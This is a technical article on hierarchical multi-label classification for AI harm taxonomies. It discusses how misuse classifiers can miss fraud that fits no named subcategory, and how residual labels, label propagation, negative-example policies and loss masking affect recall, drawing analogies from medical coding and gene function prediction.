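# Lessons from hierarchical multi-label classification for AI harm taxonomies

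## Nested labels and what makes a broad harm category complete

Many companies that run AI systems use a second, smaller model, called a misuse classifier, to screen user requests and the system's outputs for kinds of harm the company wants to stop or at least know about. The list of those kinds of harm is a harm taxonomy. It often has levels, with a broad category such as fraud near the top and a narrower one such as phishing (tricking people into giving up passwords or card numbers) beneath it. Machine-learning researchers call the task of sorting items into nested categories, where an item can belong to several at once, hierarchical multi-label classification. They developed it largely on images, text archives and gene functions, and have had years to learn what goes wrong with nested labels.

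A category is complete to the extent that it catches everything that belongs to it, including cases that none of its listed subcategories describe. Completeness matters more for harm than for most other subjects because people who misuse AI systems invent new schemes, so an operator needs the fraud category to catch fraud that nobody has named yet. A category can lose completeness at every step, from drafting the taxonomy through labelling, training and setting thresholds to making later revisions.

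### Several labels for one item

A binary classifier outputs yes or no. *Hierarchy exploitation to detect missing annotations on hierarchical multi-label classification* (2022) distinguishes multi-class classifiers, which pick one of several mutually exclusive classes, from multi-label classifiers, which can return any subset of the classes. Harm usually calls for multi-label classification. In *Opir*, a paper on a family of compact safety classifiers, Stepanov and Smechov (2026) chose it because one message can be toxic in several ways and one attack on a model can combine several tricks.

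In a hierarchy, a parent is the category directly above a child, the ancestors of a category are all those above it, and a leaf is a category with no children. The hierarchy constraint requires an item with a given label to carry all of that label's ancestors too. *Coherent Hierarchical Multi-Label Classification Networks* (Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz, 2020) gives an example from radiology. A system that annotates an image "respiratory system, stomach" must have made a mistake, because the stomach belongs to the gastrointestinal system.

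ICD-10-CM, the catalogue of diagnosis codes that American hospitals use for billing, has longer paths. *Toward Reliable Clinical Coding with Language Models* (Yuan, Strong and colleagues, 2025) traces one branch through six levels. It starts at diseases of the musculoskeletal system and connective tissue (M00-M99) and narrows to disorders of muscles (M60-M63), other disorders of muscle (M62), other specified disorders of muscle (M62.8), muscle spasm (M62.83) and finally muscle spasm of the back (M62.830). A coder who writes M62.830 also implies the five categories above it. Only leaf codes are valid for billing. There are about 72,000 of them, and a coder may have to choose up to twelve for a single clinical note.

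Under the billing rule, a coder cannot stop at an inner category such as M62. Even a vague finding needs a leaf, so ICD-10-CM includes leaves such as R79.9, "abnormal finding of blood chemistry, unspecified". *Evaluation Measures for Hierarchical Classification* (2013) instead assumes that an item may belong to any class in the hierarchy, not only a leaf. Harm taxonomies need to allow this too, unless they have a leaf for leftover cases. For example, a request for help with a new kind of scam is fraud, but the taxonomy may have no more specific label for it.

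The ICD-10-CM branch is part of a tree, in which every category has one parent. In a directed acyclic graph, a category can have several parents, as long as no chain of parents leads back to the category where it started. The Gene Ontology, a shared vocabulary for what genes do, is such a graph, and its entry for the synthesis of hexose sugars has two parents. The WHO, which maintains the international disease classification, uses both structures. In the database underlying ICD-11, the current edition, tuberculosis meningitis is classified as both an infection and a brain disease. The WHO derives simpler lists from that database for reporting deaths and illnesses. Each entity in these lists has a single parent and doesn't overlap with others, so that the counts add up.

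### How harm taxonomies are built

Most harm taxonomies are small by comparison. In *Safety Systems Watch What the Model Says, Not What the Child Says*, Egal and Taskin (2026) audited 17 taxonomies, benchmarks and usage policies, the largest of which had 26 categories. Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety has four. Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, has a flat list under a single verdict. According to Mozilla.ai's documentation page *Llama Guard*, the model writes "safe", or "unsafe" followed by the codes of the hazards it found. The benchmark *BELLS-O* (2026) also uses a flat list. OpenAI's *Moderation* guide describes a shallow hierarchy in which the category names show the nesting, as in "harassment" and "harassment/threatening".

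Two-level designs include CatQA, which *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety* (2026) uses to build its test prompts, and the taxonomy of *CHILLGuard* (2026), a Chinese-language guard model whose categories follow Chinese regulations. Three levels are rarer. Stepanov and Smechov use 16 labels at the first level, 126 at the second and 854 at the third, and *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a report on an open classifier for incoming requests, goes further.

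| Taxonomy | Top level | Second level | Third level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azure AI Content Safety | 4 | none | none |
| *BELLS-O* | 11 | none | none |
| Llama Guard 3 | 14 | none | none |
| OpenAI moderation model | 6 | 7 | none |
| *CHILLGuard* | 5 | 31 | none |
| CatQA | 11 | 55 | none |
| *HaloGuard 1.0* | 46 | 490 | 2,940 |

Of HaloGuard's 46 top-level entries, 17 describe harmless material, which the developers included so that the model would learn what not to flag. The 2,940 subcategories serve mainly to generate training examples and trace failures. The running model chooses among 75 labels, and the deployed interface then reduces its choice to safe or unsafe, so even a very deep taxonomy can produce a binary result for the user.

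Size is also a poor guide to where a taxonomy files a given harm. CatQA has a category for fraud and deception, which includes phishing and identity theft, but it files investment scams and financial fraud under economic harm. An operator who adopted CatQA and counted its fraud category would therefore miss investment scams, however good the classifier. Giving investment scams a second parent category would fix this, but the category totals would then overlap.

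### A hundred fraud requests

In a small invented taxonomy, fraud has three listed children: phishing, investment fraud and identity theft. Identity theft has a second parent, privacy, so a request with that label must also carry both "fraud" and "privacy". In this example, of 100 requests that really are fraud, 40 ask for help with phishing, 30 with investment fraud and 10 with identity theft.

The other 20 fit none of the children. One user wants to send fake invoices to a company's accounts department, another wants an appeal for a charity that does not exist, and a third wants to inflate an insurance claim. These are residual cases, which belong to the parent but to no listed child. Real taxonomies have them too. OpenAI's guide gives "how to shoplift" as an example of its category "illicit". That question belongs to the parent alone, because the only child, "illicit/violent", covers violence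 and the procurement of weapons.

In actual requests, the categories overlap more than this. An email that promotes a fake fund and links to a fake login page is both investment fraud and phishing. The arithmetic here treats the child categories as mutually exclusive, so each request counts once and the shares add up to 100%.

### Scores, thresholds and errors

A classifier normally gives each category a score between 0 and 1 and flags those that reach a threshold set by the operator. Recall is the share of true cases that the system flags, and precision is the share of flagged cases that are true. Lowering a threshold never reduces recall, but it usually reduces precision. *HaloGuard 1.0* notes that a consumer chatbot and a research environment may reasonably apply different thresholds to the same scores.

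Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz apply the hierarchy constraint to scores. If a child never scores higher than its parent, no common threshold can flag the child without also flagging the parent. A child that scores higher is a hierarchy violation. OpenAI's guide includes one in its sample output for a still from a war film, where "harassment/threatening" scores 0.0022 and "harassment" scores 0.0012, although OpenAI defines threatening harassment as a kind of harassment. Both scores are far too low to trigger a flag, and the other six parent-child pairs in the sample are in the right order, but the example shows that a classifier's scores can violate the hierarchy even when its taxonomy is sensible.

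### Consistency and completeness

Under the hierarchy constraint, a phishing request is also fraud, but a fraud request need not belong to any of the listed child categories. Each child is a subset of the parent, and the residual cases are those in the parent but in none of the children. The constraint places no requirement on these cases, and a classifier that never flags anything satisfies it.

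A more plausible system, which flags fraud exactly when it flags phishing, investment fraud or identity theft, also satisfies the constraint. But if the three detectors respond only to their own kinds of fraud, the system misses all 20 residual cases. Conversely, a system could flag fraud on all 100 requests and correctly label the ten cases of identity theft, but omit the "privacy" label each time. It would break the constraint ten times, yet its fraud category would be complete. Checks for hierarchy violations test whether the labels on each item are consistent with each other, so they cannot measure completeness, which depends on which items get the parent label at all.

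Deployed systems differ in whether they can flag content that fits none of their listed categories. According to OpenAI's *Moderations* reference page, the overall "flagged" field is true if any of the 13 categories is flagged, so content that triggers none of them passes. Llama Guard 3 instead outputs "safe" or "unsafe" before it lists any category codes. The *Llama Guard 3 8B* model card listed under Microsoft describes using the probability of that first word as the score for "unsafe" and applying a threshold to it. In principle, the score can be high for a request that no code describes, but Meta trained the model on the same 14 categories that the codes cover, so testing is needed to find out how often this happens.

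A harm can also fall outside every parent category. Egal and Taskin found 144 categories whose definitions were clear enough to classify, and none of them covers a child who tells a chatbot that another person is hurting them. Several of the taxonomies do include child abuse, as content a model must not produce or a user must not seek. The researchers then sent five invented disclosures to six consumer chatbots. None of the 30 replies included the kind of open follow-up question that specialists in interviewing children recommend. The test had no comparison system that included the missing category, so it cannot prove that the category's absence caused the poor replies. However, no score for an existing category was designed to detect these cases.

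### Recall at the parent

For a parent category that does exist, a short formula shows where recall comes from. Let *s* be the share of the parent's true cases that are of a certain kind, and *q* the probability that the system flags the parent for a case of that kind. With *n* listed children and the subscript *r* for residual cases,

parent recall = *s*₁*q*₁ + *s*₂*q*₂ + … + *sₙqₙ* + *sᵣqᵣ*

The table applies it to the 100 fraud requests. In the middle column, the system labels a request as fraud only when it assigns one of fraud's child labels, and it catches 90% of the requests under each child. In the last column, fraud also has its own score, which catches 70% of the residual cases.

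| Kind of request | True cases | Flagged as fraud, children only | Flagged as fraud, parent score added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | 40 | 36 | 36 |
| Investment fraud | 30 | 27 | 27 |
| Identity theft | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| Residual | 20 | 0 | 14 |
| Total | 100 | 72 | 86 |

Parent recall is therefore 72% without the extra score and 86% with it. The second figure is slightly low, since a fraud score would presumably also catch some of the eight listed cases that the child labels miss.

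Even if the detectors for the listed children caught every case of those types, parent recall would reach only 80%. Raising the recall of all three detectors from 90% to 95% lifts parent recall from 72% to 76%. Leaving them at 90% and adding a fraud score that caught only one in five residual cases would produce the same gain.

Even when the parent label depends on its children, the residual term is seldom exactly zero, because child detectors sometimes flag cases that belong to none of the child labels. A phishing detector may well react to the fake invoice, which is a deceptive e-mail, and then the child label is wrong but the parent label is right. If a quarter of the residual cases were caught this way, parent recall would be 77%, though that gain isn't dependable. Using the fraud score to catch more residual cases can also lower precision. If the children-only system flags 8 harmless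 requests along with its 72 true ones, its precision is 90%. If the fraud score then adds 14 residual cases and 20 more harmless requests, precision falls to about 75%. An operator who sends flagged requests to a human reviewer might accept that drop in exchange for the extra cases, while one who blocks automatically might not.

### What depends on the broad category

Recall at the parent label matters because operators often act on that label. OpenAI advises developers to use the overall flag for a first decision and then consult the individual categories for logging, routing and review. *HaloGuard 1.0* describes an application that takes a coarse verdict and then allows the request, blocks it, passes it to a larger model, logs it or escalates it to a person. If the classifier fails to apply the parent label to a residual case, the case is not blocked, and it never reaches a reviewer who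 might have recognised a new kind of fraud and proposed a name for it.

The children-only system also distorts trend reports, though less obviously. Suppose half of the phishers switch to unlisted schemes over the following months, so the 100 requests now include 20 phishing cases and 40 residual ones. The amount of fraud hasn't changed, but the children-only system flags 54 requests, down from 72, and a report based on it shows fraud falling by a quarter. With the parent's own score, the count falls from 86 to 82.

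## Places in the taxonomy for harms that no subcategory names

A request for fake invoices is fraud, but it isn't phishing, investment fraud or identity theft. If those are the only subcategories of fraud and every fraud request must have one, the annotator has to pick a wrong subcategory or leave the request out of fraud. Designers can prevent this by adding a residual category, letting annotators stop at the parent category, or giving them a free-text field.

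Here, a residual category would be a fourth child called "other fraud". Every fraud request would then have a leaf, and a reviewer could pull up all the requests that fit no named subcategory at once. But the label alone would not distinguish a fake invoice from a fake charity.

Assigning a harm only to its parent category requires no extra label. OpenAI's "illicit" category works this way for the question about shoplifting. But a "fraud" label with no subcategory is ambiguous, because it may mean that no subcategory fit, that the request was too vague to place in one, or that the annotator was in a hurry.

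A free-text field lets the annotator write "fake invoices to a company" next to the fraud label, a detail someone will need later to define a new subcategory. But annotators describe the same scheme in different words, so someone must sort the descriptions into categories before a classifier can learn those categories.

### "Other specified" and "unspecified" in medicine

American medical coders must always choose a leaf code, so ICD-10-CM often has two leaf codes for conditions that the named diagnoses leave out. Under the CDC's official *ICD 10 CM October 1 2026 FY27 Guidelines* (2026), a coder uses "other specified" when the medical record gives details for which no specific code exists, and "unspecified" when the record gives too little detail to choose a more specific code. The WHO's *ICD-11 Reference Guide* makes the same distinction for the international edition.

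The family I49, "other cardiac arrhythmias", shows the difference. Unbound Medicine's *I49.9* lists six groups in the family, I49.0 to I49.5, mostly for particular heart rhythm disorders. It then lists I49.8, "other specified cardiac arrhythmias", and I49.9, "cardiac arrhythmia, unspecified".

Suppose a coder has three patients' charts. One doctor wrote "sick sinus syndrome", which has its own code, I49.5. Another wrote "Brugada syndrome", an inherited disorder that can cause sudden death. That diagnosis is as specific as the first, but until the end of September 2026 it had no code of its own, so the coder would have used I49.8. The third doctor wrote only "cardiac arrhythmia", which could mean either syndrome or something else, so the coder uses I49.9.

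RapidClaims' *I49.8 Other specified cardiac arrhythmias*, a software vendor's copy of the 2026 entry, lists four conditions under the code: Brugada syndrome, coronary sinus rhythm disorder, ectopic rhythm disorder and nodal rhythm disorder. The CDC calls conditions listed this way inclusion terms and warns that the lists are not necessarily exhaustive. The guidelines for "other fraud" could likewise list fake invoices, fake charities and inflated insurance claims without making any of them a category.

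The CDC calls "unspecified" diagnosis codes "acceptable, even necessary", for example when a doctor has established that a patient has pneumonia but not which type. The rules prohibit choosing a specific code that the record does not support or ordering medically unnecessary tests just to get a more specific code.

Sometimes the missing detail is in a part of the record that the coder has not read. *Experimental Evaluation and Development of a Silver-Standard for the MIMIC-III Clinical Coding* (Searle, Ibrahim and Dobson, 2020) examined the diagnosis lists in discharge summaries from a Boston hospital's intensive care unit. The hospital often assigned specific diabetes codes, but the lists often omitted the type of diabetes, how well it was controlled or what complications it had caused. A coder who read only the list would have to choose a vaguer code than one who had the whole record.

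### What a merged label hides

When an ICD-10-CM category has no "unspecified" code, coders may also use "other specified" for unspecified cases. This saves a code, but a rising count could then mean either that the classification lacks a category or that doctors are writing vaguer notes. A new code would help only if a category is missing.

The same is true of fraud. Suppose that, besides the hundred requests in the example, ten users ask for something like "a message that gets money out of this man before he works it out". These are clearly fraud, but each could be phishing, a fake fund or a scheme nobody has listed. They differ from the 20 residual cases, where the scheme is plain and only the category is missing. Each design labels the two kinds as follows:

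| Design | Request for fake invoices | Vague request for money |
|---|---|---|
| One residual child | other fraud | other fraud |
| Stopping at the parent | fraud | fraud |
| Parent plus free text | fraud, "fake invoices" | fraud, "scheme unclear" |
| Two residual children | other specified fraud | unspecified fraud |

With a single residual child, "other fraud" holds 30 requests, 10 of them vague. If only the vague requests double the next month, the count rises to 40 and looks like a wave of new schemes. If instead the vague requests stop and ten more users ask for fake invoices, the count stays at 30, and the operator misses the growth of a scheme that may deserve its own category.

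The two kinds also need different follow-up. Someone should review the residual cases, looking for new subcategories to define. For a vague request, the next step is to read the rest of the conversation, if the operator has it. A classifier that sees one message at a time will label more fraud as unspecified than one that sees the whole exchange.

Assuming the most common explanation for a vague case, instead of labeling it "unspecified", can distort the counts. According to the WHO, the ICD before its eighth revision classified an aortic aneurysm with no stated cause as the result of syphilis. Annotators who file every vague scam under phishing, because most scams they see are phishing, would inflate the phishing count in the same way.

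### How annotators extended the Aegis 2.0 taxonomy

Harm taxonomies often include a category for harms that no other category covers. *HaloGuard 1.0* has a catch-all policy, and Stepanov and Smechov include an "other or uncertain" branch, which combines the two cases ICD separates. *AEGIS2.0* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2025), which describes a dataset that the chip company Nvidia built for training safety classifiers, gives the fullest account of how such a label feeds back into a taxonomy.

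The taxonomy started with 12 core categories: hate, sexual content, sexual content involving minors, suicide and self-harm, violence, threats, harassment, profanity, weapons, controlled substances, privacy and criminal planning. Fraud was not among them. Twelve annotators labelled prompts and conversations, with at least three annotations per item. When text was harmful but no category applied, they chose "Other". They then either picked from a list of possible further categories or described the hazard in their own words, with an explanation.

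The researchers later standardised these entries into nine additional categories:

- illegal activity
- immoral or unethical content
- unauthorised advice
- politics, misinformation and conspiracy
- fraud and deception
- copyright, trademark and plagiarism
- high-risk government decision-making
- malware
- manipulation

This taxonomy gained its fraud category through the residual label. It is unclear how much the annotators discovered themselves, because they could choose from suggestions as well as write freely, and some of the nine may have been among the suggestions from the start.

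The nine categories that Ghosh and colleagues call "fine-grained" are in effect children of "Other", not of the core categories. One of them, "illegal activity", is broader than the core category "guns and illegal weapons". The researchers could fold all nine back into "Other" for an experiment.

Ghosh and colleagues trained a model twice on the same samples, with the same safe and unsafe labels but different instructions. One set of instructions named the nine categories, while the other grouped them all under "Other". They compared the two models on four tests drawn from outside datasets, using F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall. The model trained with the category names averaged 0.803, against 0.787 for the other. They conclude that a more detailed taxonomy also helps a model tell safe from unsafe.

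The detailed results give that conclusion little support. Nearly all of the net gain came from one test of model responses, where F1 rose from 0.789 to 0.847. On OpenAI's moderation data, F1 fell from 0.789 to 0.759. After the researchers added 5,200 examples of a model declining harmful requests, the model without the names did better, averaging 0.813 against 0.808 for the model given them. The names are useful for explaining a decision to a user or sorting cases for review, but this experiment does not show that they reliably help a model detect harm.

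Aegis annotators used the label "Needs Caution" both when they were unsure whether text was harmful and when it had too little context for them to choose a label. Text that is clearly harmful but too vague to place has no separate label. "Needs Caution" was the majority label for 3,840 of the 29,048 items that people annotated, or 13%. An operator can treat these items as safe or unsafe, depending on how strict it wants to be. The researchers treated them as safe in all their reported experiments, so a harmful request could become a training example of safe text because it was vague.

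### When "safe" means "not on the list"

In Aegis, annotators label text "Safe" if it is not toxic and "Other" if it is toxic but fits no named category. The instructions also let them choose "Safe" by elimination, which works only if they remember to rule out "Other" as well as the named categories.

When a list of harms is closed, even careful annotators can mark a harmful item safe by elimination. BeaverTails, an earlier dataset that Ghosh and colleagues compare with their own, has human labels for 14 harm categories. Suppose the instructions for such a list define a safe item as one that falls under none of its categories. An annotator who recognises a harm outside the list must then mark the item safe.

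The same definition also distorts the test results. If the annotators of the hundred fraud requests had only the three subcategories to choose from, they would label the 20 residual cases as safe. A classifier that catches the other 80 and misses all 20 would then have a measured recall of 100%, although its true recall is 80%. A better classifier that flags all 100 would appear to have 20 false alarms and a precision of 80%. A developer choosing between them on these figures would pick the first, which misses every fraud request outside the three subcategories.

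When no subcategory fits a harmful item, a residual label or permission to stop at the parent category keeps annotators from having to label it "safe". Either option adds little work. Free text helps only if the annotator can also mark the item as harmful, because an item with the note "fake invoices" still counts as safe if its label is "safe".

### The case against residual categories

Residual categories such as "other fraud" can collect examples that belong elsewhere, and they are awkward for a classifier to learn. Fake invoices, appeals for charities that don't exist and inflated insurance claims have little in common except that they are fraud. To recognise "other fraud", a model has to learn both what fraud is and which requests fall outside the three named subcategories. The second requirement changes whenever someone edits the list. Once "invoice fraud" becomes a subcategory, every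 invoice request still labelled "other fraud" is mislabelled. A tired annotator can also use "other" to avoid a difficult choice between two existing subcategories.

The results from Aegis partly support this objection. Ghosh and colleagues describe the nine categories that came out of "Other" as sparse, and "immoral or unethical" is barely more specific than "Other". However, this sparseness does not show that unlisted harms are rare in use, because the prompts came from four existing collections and the counts depend on what those collections contain. To learn how often "other" would apply, an operator has to label a sample of its own traffic.

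The objection is strongest against a model trained to predict the residual label, which a classifier doesn't need to do. Annotators and reviewers can use "other fraud" while the classifier learns "fraud" directly, with the 20 residual cases among its positive examples. Like phishing and investment fraud, those cases involve someone deceiving another person for gain, which is what the parent category should capture. The Aegis experiment is consistent with this approach. Grouping nine very different harms under "Other" did little or no damage to the model's safe-or-unsafe decision, which it learned from separate labels.

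Medical coding offers weaker support for the idea that broad categories are easier to get right. Yuan and colleagues tested 13 models on outpatient notes, and the best had an F1 of 43.0 out of 100 for exact codes. That score rose to 49.6 when they also accepted codes that matched one level up, and to 53.8 at two levels up, so some of the wrong codes were in the right family. But looser marking can only raise the score, and the researchers asked for exact codes throughout, so the gain is weak evidence of how well a model would do if it learned the broad categories directly.

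If the parent has its own score, the system can find likely residual cases by listing requests that score high for fraud and low for every child. In the earlier example, the fraud score caught 14 of the 20 residual cases and also flagged 20 harmless requests. If it also caught four of the eight listed cases that the child detectors had missed, the review queue would hold 38 requests. A reviewer would still have to sort them, labeling 14 "other fraud", giving four their proper child label and discarding the 20 harmless requests.

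Someone also has to act when similar cases accumulate. Brugada syndrome was moved out of the residual code I49.8 because people asked for a separate code. The SADS Foundation's *ICD-10 Codes*, a page for families with inherited heart-rhythm disorders, says doctors use the codes to bill insurers and get treatment covered. The foundation sought codes for Brugada syndrome and two related conditions, and all three were on the agenda of the CDC's *ICD-10 Coordination and Maintenance Committee Meeting* (2025) that September. According to RapidClaims' *New ICD-10-CM codes for FY2027*, Brugada syndrome is now I49.81 and ventricular bigeminy, another rhythm disorder, is I49.82. A smaller residual code, I49.89, covers the other specified arrhythmias.

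A hospital that wants to count its earlier Brugada patients has to reread their charts, because several conditions shared the old code. An operator that deletes user requests after a few weeks can't reread them, so it needs the annotators' free-text notes. If those notes show that 12 of the 20 requests labeled "other fraud" were for fake invoices, the operator can add "invoice fraud" as a fourth named subcategory and keep "other fraud" for the remaining eight and for schemes that appear later.

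## Turning annotations into training labels at every level

An annotator who labels a request "phishing" names one category, but a classifier for the whole taxonomy needs a target for every category. Each target can be yes, no or unknown. Some targets follow logically from the annotator's label, and the rest depend on how the developer converts annotations into training data. Several common ways of converting them make broad categories less complete.

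### Copying labels upward

Upward propagation adds all of a label's ancestors to the item. The Gene Ontology follows this rule, so a protein annotated with a specific function also has every broader function above it, and one new finding can add many labels. In *The impact of incomplete knowledge on the evaluation of protein function prediction*, Jiang, Clark and colleagues (2014) counted the terms that proteins gained between 2011 and 2014, including every broader term above each new one. Twenty-one proteins each gained more than 100 terms in the part of the ontology that covers biological processes. In *Revisiting Hierarchical Text Classification*, Plaud, Labeau and colleagues (2024) apply the same rule to documents.

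Of the 100 fraud requests in the running example, only the 20 residual cases are labeled "fraud" directly, and the other 80 are labeled with a subcategory. After propagation, all 100 have the label "fraud", and the 10 identity theft cases also have the label "privacy". A developer who skips this step trains the fraud classifier on only 20 positive examples, none of which is phishing.

Negative labels propagate in the opposite direction, from parent to child. If a reviewer decides that a request isn't fraud, it can't be phishing either, so a "no" for the parent category also applies to all its children. But a request labeled "no" for phishing could still be another kind of fraud.

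Propagation also copies annotators' mistakes, though some leave the parent label correct. If an annotator files an investment scam under phishing, the request still gets a correct "fraud" label. But if they mistake a bank's real security notice for phishing, they create a false positive at both levels.

Propagating labels up the hierarchy early also saves examples that a developer might otherwise discard. *DEEPred*, a paper on a system for predicting protein functions, required at least 30 annotated proteins per term, which eliminated about four in five terms (25,257 of 31,352). A developer who drops a subcategory because it has too few examples can still use them as positives for the parent, provided their labels were propagated first.

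However, propagation can't help the 20 residual cases if annotators could choose only from the three subcategories. Those requests have no harm label to copy upward, so what the fraud classifier learns from them depends on how the developer treats missing labels.

### What an absent label means

The Gene Ontology rarely records that a protein lacks a function. *Negative Example Selection for Protein Function Prediction* (Youngs, Penfold-Brown and colleagues, 2014) explains that a gene with no annotation for a function may lack it, or may have it but not yet be annotated. Biologists call this the open-world assumption. *Phylogenetic Profiling* warns that evaluations are biased if they count every prediction missing from the reference data as a false positive. More laboratory work can't fully resolve this uncertainty, according to *Automatic Gene Function Prediction in the 2020's*, because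 a protein might perform a function only under certain conditions.

In harm data, labels are missing for more ordinary reasons. An annotator may stop at the first category that fits, or a developer may merge two datasets whose annotators used different lists of categories. When an operator adds "invoice fraud" to its taxonomy, every request labelled earlier lacks the new label, including those that ask for fake invoices.

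Some categories are missing more labels than others. *A thorough analysis of the contribution of experimental, derived and sequence-based predicted protein-protein interactions* compares species and notes that a correct prediction is much more likely to count as a false positive in tomato than in yeast, because biologists know yeast far better. Similarly, a detector for a new kind of fraud will look imprecise at first, partly because few of the requests it should catch have that label yet.

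Missing labels can make a measured score too low or too high. Suppose a test set has 100 requests labelled "phishing", and a classifier flags 100 requests, 60 of them correctly. Reviewers then find 50 more phishing requests that the original annotators had missed. The corrected score depends on how many of the 50 the classifier had already flagged:

| State of the labels | Precision | Recall | F1 |
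|---|---|---|---|
| Original labels | 60% | 60% | 0.60 |
| 50 added, 30 already flagged | 90% | 60% | 0.72 |
| 50 added, 15 already flagged | 75% | 50% | 0.60 |
| 50 added, none flagged | 60% | 40% | 0.48 |

Jiang and colleagues give a formula for the case where recall is the same on the new labels as on the old ones. If *R* is recall and *ρ* is the number of new labels divided by the number of old ones, then

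change in F1 = F1 × *ρ* × (2*R* − F1) / (2*R* + *ρ* × F1)

With the figures above, this comes to 0.12. The change is always positive for a classifier that gets anything right, so under this assumption incomplete labels make a classifier look worse than it is. They consider it more realistic that recall drops on the new labels, because the classifier learned from the same limited knowledge that the old labels were based on. When they halved recall on the new labels in a simulation, F1 changed much less.

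They also simulated re-evaluations on real protein data and concluded that large evaluations are "almost surprisingly reliable". That is reassuring for comparisons between methods, but less so for residual harms. If the annotators and the classifier learned from the same list of frauds, both may miss the same unlisted scheme, as in the last row of the table. In that case, the original F1 of 0.60 was too high.

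One remedy is to wait for new annotations and score earlier predictions against them. *On the state of protein function prediction* (Ramola, De Paolis Kaluza and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest in which 70 research groups submitted predictions, and the organisers scored them on proteins that gained experimental annotations over the next five years. Performance was weaker on proteins that already had some annotations of the same type and then gained more. An operator could likewise store its classifier's scores and compare them with labels that reviewers add months later, if it keeps the requests that long.

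### Choosing negative examples

When each category has its own yes-or-no classifier, each classifier needs positive and negative training examples. Silla and Freitas describe several policies for choosing them in their 2011 survey of hierarchical classification. These policies depend on an item's most specific label, so the developer has to record which label the annotator chose and which ones propagation added.

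| Policy | Positives for a category | Negatives |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusive | Items with that category as their most specific label | All other items |
| Less exclusive | Items with that category as their most specific label | All other items except those of its descendants |
| Less inclusive | Its own items and those of its descendants | All other items |
| Inclusive | Its own items and those of its descendants | All other items except those that stop at one of its ancestors |
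| Siblings | Its own items and those of its descendants | Items of its siblings and their descendants |

Take one request labelled only "phishing" and another labelled only "fraud". Every policy makes the phishing request a positive for phishing and the fraud request a positive for fraud. The policies differ on what each request teaches the other classifier:

| Policy | Phishing request, when training "fraud" | Fraud-only request, when training "phishing" |
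|---|---|---|
| Exclusive | negative | negative |
| Less exclusive | left out | negative |
| Less inclusive | positive | negative |
| Inclusive | positive | left out |
| Siblings | positive | left out |

The exclusive policy trains the fraud classifier to reject phishing. Of the hundred requests, it labels only the 20 residual cases as positives and the other 80 as negatives. A classifier that learned these labels perfectly would have 20% recall for fraud. The less exclusive policy removes the 80 from the negatives but doesn't add them to the positives, so the classifier still has only 20 examples of fraud. The other three policies use all 100 as positives.

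The exclusive, less exclusive and less inclusive policies all make the request labelled only as fraud a negative example for the phishing classifier. This is correct if the request is for a fake invoice, and it gives the classifier a useful example of a deceptive e-mail that isn't phishing. But it may be wrong if the request is vague, so the developer needs separate labels, "other specified fraud" and "unspecified fraud", to tell these cases apart.

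Those two residual labels need different treatment. "Other specified fraud" can serve as an ordinary sibling of phishing, so its items are negatives for phishing under either the inclusive or the siblings policy. Some "unspecified fraud" items may well be phishing, even though the taxonomy lists that label as a sibling. The developer should relabel all items with that label as plain "fraud" before applying a policy, so that both policies leave them out of the training data for phishing.

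The siblings policy has other problems in a harm taxonomy. Harmless requests belong to no sibling of fraud, so the fraud classifier's training data would include none unless the taxonomy had a harmless category next to fraud. Identity theft has two parents and falls under both fraud and a sibling of fraud, so the policy makes the same request both a positive and a negative example for fraud. A developer has to remove such requests from the negatives. Siblings can also overlap. If an e-mail is both investment fraud and phishing but is labeled only as investment fraud, the policy uses it as a negative example for phishing.

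Overlap of this kind may explain why sibling functions were a poor source of negatives when Youngs and colleagues compared ways of choosing negatives for protein functions. Each method chose negatives using the human gene annotations of October 2010, and a choice counted as an error if the gene had been annotated with the function by October 2012. Taking genes from sibling functions did no better than choosing at random, and neither did treating every unannotated gene as a negative.

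Their own method, SNOB, made the fewest errors. For each gene, it takes the recorded functions, calculates how often genes with each of those functions also have the target function, and averages the results. It then selects the genes with the lowest averages as negative examples. For phishing, such a method would avoid requests labelled "investment fraud" if the two labels often occur together, and prefer requests about an unrelated topic such as illegal drugs.

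But negatives that are safe in this sense are also easy to tell apart from the positives. Youngs and colleagues point out that a classifier generally learns more from negatives that resemble its positives. For example, a phishing detector trained with drug requests as its negatives could succeed by flagging any mention of a bank.

*HaloGuard 1.0* avoids the problem by writing its own negatives. For each harmful subcategory, the developers generate harmless counterparts that keep the topic and much of the vocabulary but change the intent, using angles such as law, history, journalism and detection. The build fails if any subcategory lacks its counterparts. The counterpart of a request for a phishing e-mail might ask how staff can recognise one. That counterpart is a known negative for both phishing and fraud. It can't teach a classifier to tell phishing from other fraud, but verified residual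 cases can.

### Leaving unknown labels out of the loss

A neural network usually learns all the categories together, so a developer can't simply leave a fraud-only request out of the training set for phishing. Masking has the same effect for one label at a time. During training, the network receives a penalty for each category, and the sum of these penalties is the loss that training reduces. A mask multiplies each penalty by 1 if the target is known and by 0 if it isn't:

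loss = *m*₁*ℓ*₁ + *m*₂*ℓ*₂ + … + *mₖℓₖ*

With the usual penalty, binary cross-entropy, *ℓ* is −ln *p* for a positive with score *p*, and −ln(1 − *p*) for a negative.

Suppose a model scores a vague request for "a message that gets money out of this man" at 0.6 for fraud and, for fraud's three child labels, 0.5 for phishing, 0.2 for investment fraud and 0.1 for identity theft. The fraud label contributes 0.51 to the loss. If the training file marks the three children as negatives, they add 0.69, 0.22 and 0.11. Two-thirds of the loss then comes from labels that nobody checked, and training pushes the phishing score down hardest. If the children are masked, only the fraud label's 0.51 remains. In a system that flags fraud only through its children, training without the mask would teach the model to miss requests like this one.

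The targets for the running example could look like this:

| Request | Fraud | Phishing | Investment fraud | Identity theft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing, with all children checked | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Phishing, annotator stopped at first match | 1 | 1 | masked | masked |
| Fake invoice, "other specified fraud" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Vague request, "unspecified fraud" | 1 | masked | masked | masked |
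| Harmless, checked for fraud | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "Safe" in a dataset that never covered fraud | masked | masked | masked | masked |

Plaud and colleagues mask the loss according to the hierarchy, so that it covers only an item's labels and the siblings of those labels. A phishing request therefore trains the model to distinguish fraud from the other top-level categories and phishing from the other two kinds of fraud, but it doesn't train the subcategories of unrelated harms. A request labelled only "fraud" trains the top level but not fraud's subcategories. This handles coarse labels well, but the mask depends on the shape of the tree, not on what the annotator checked. In the second row above, it would still treat investment fraud and identity theft as negatives.

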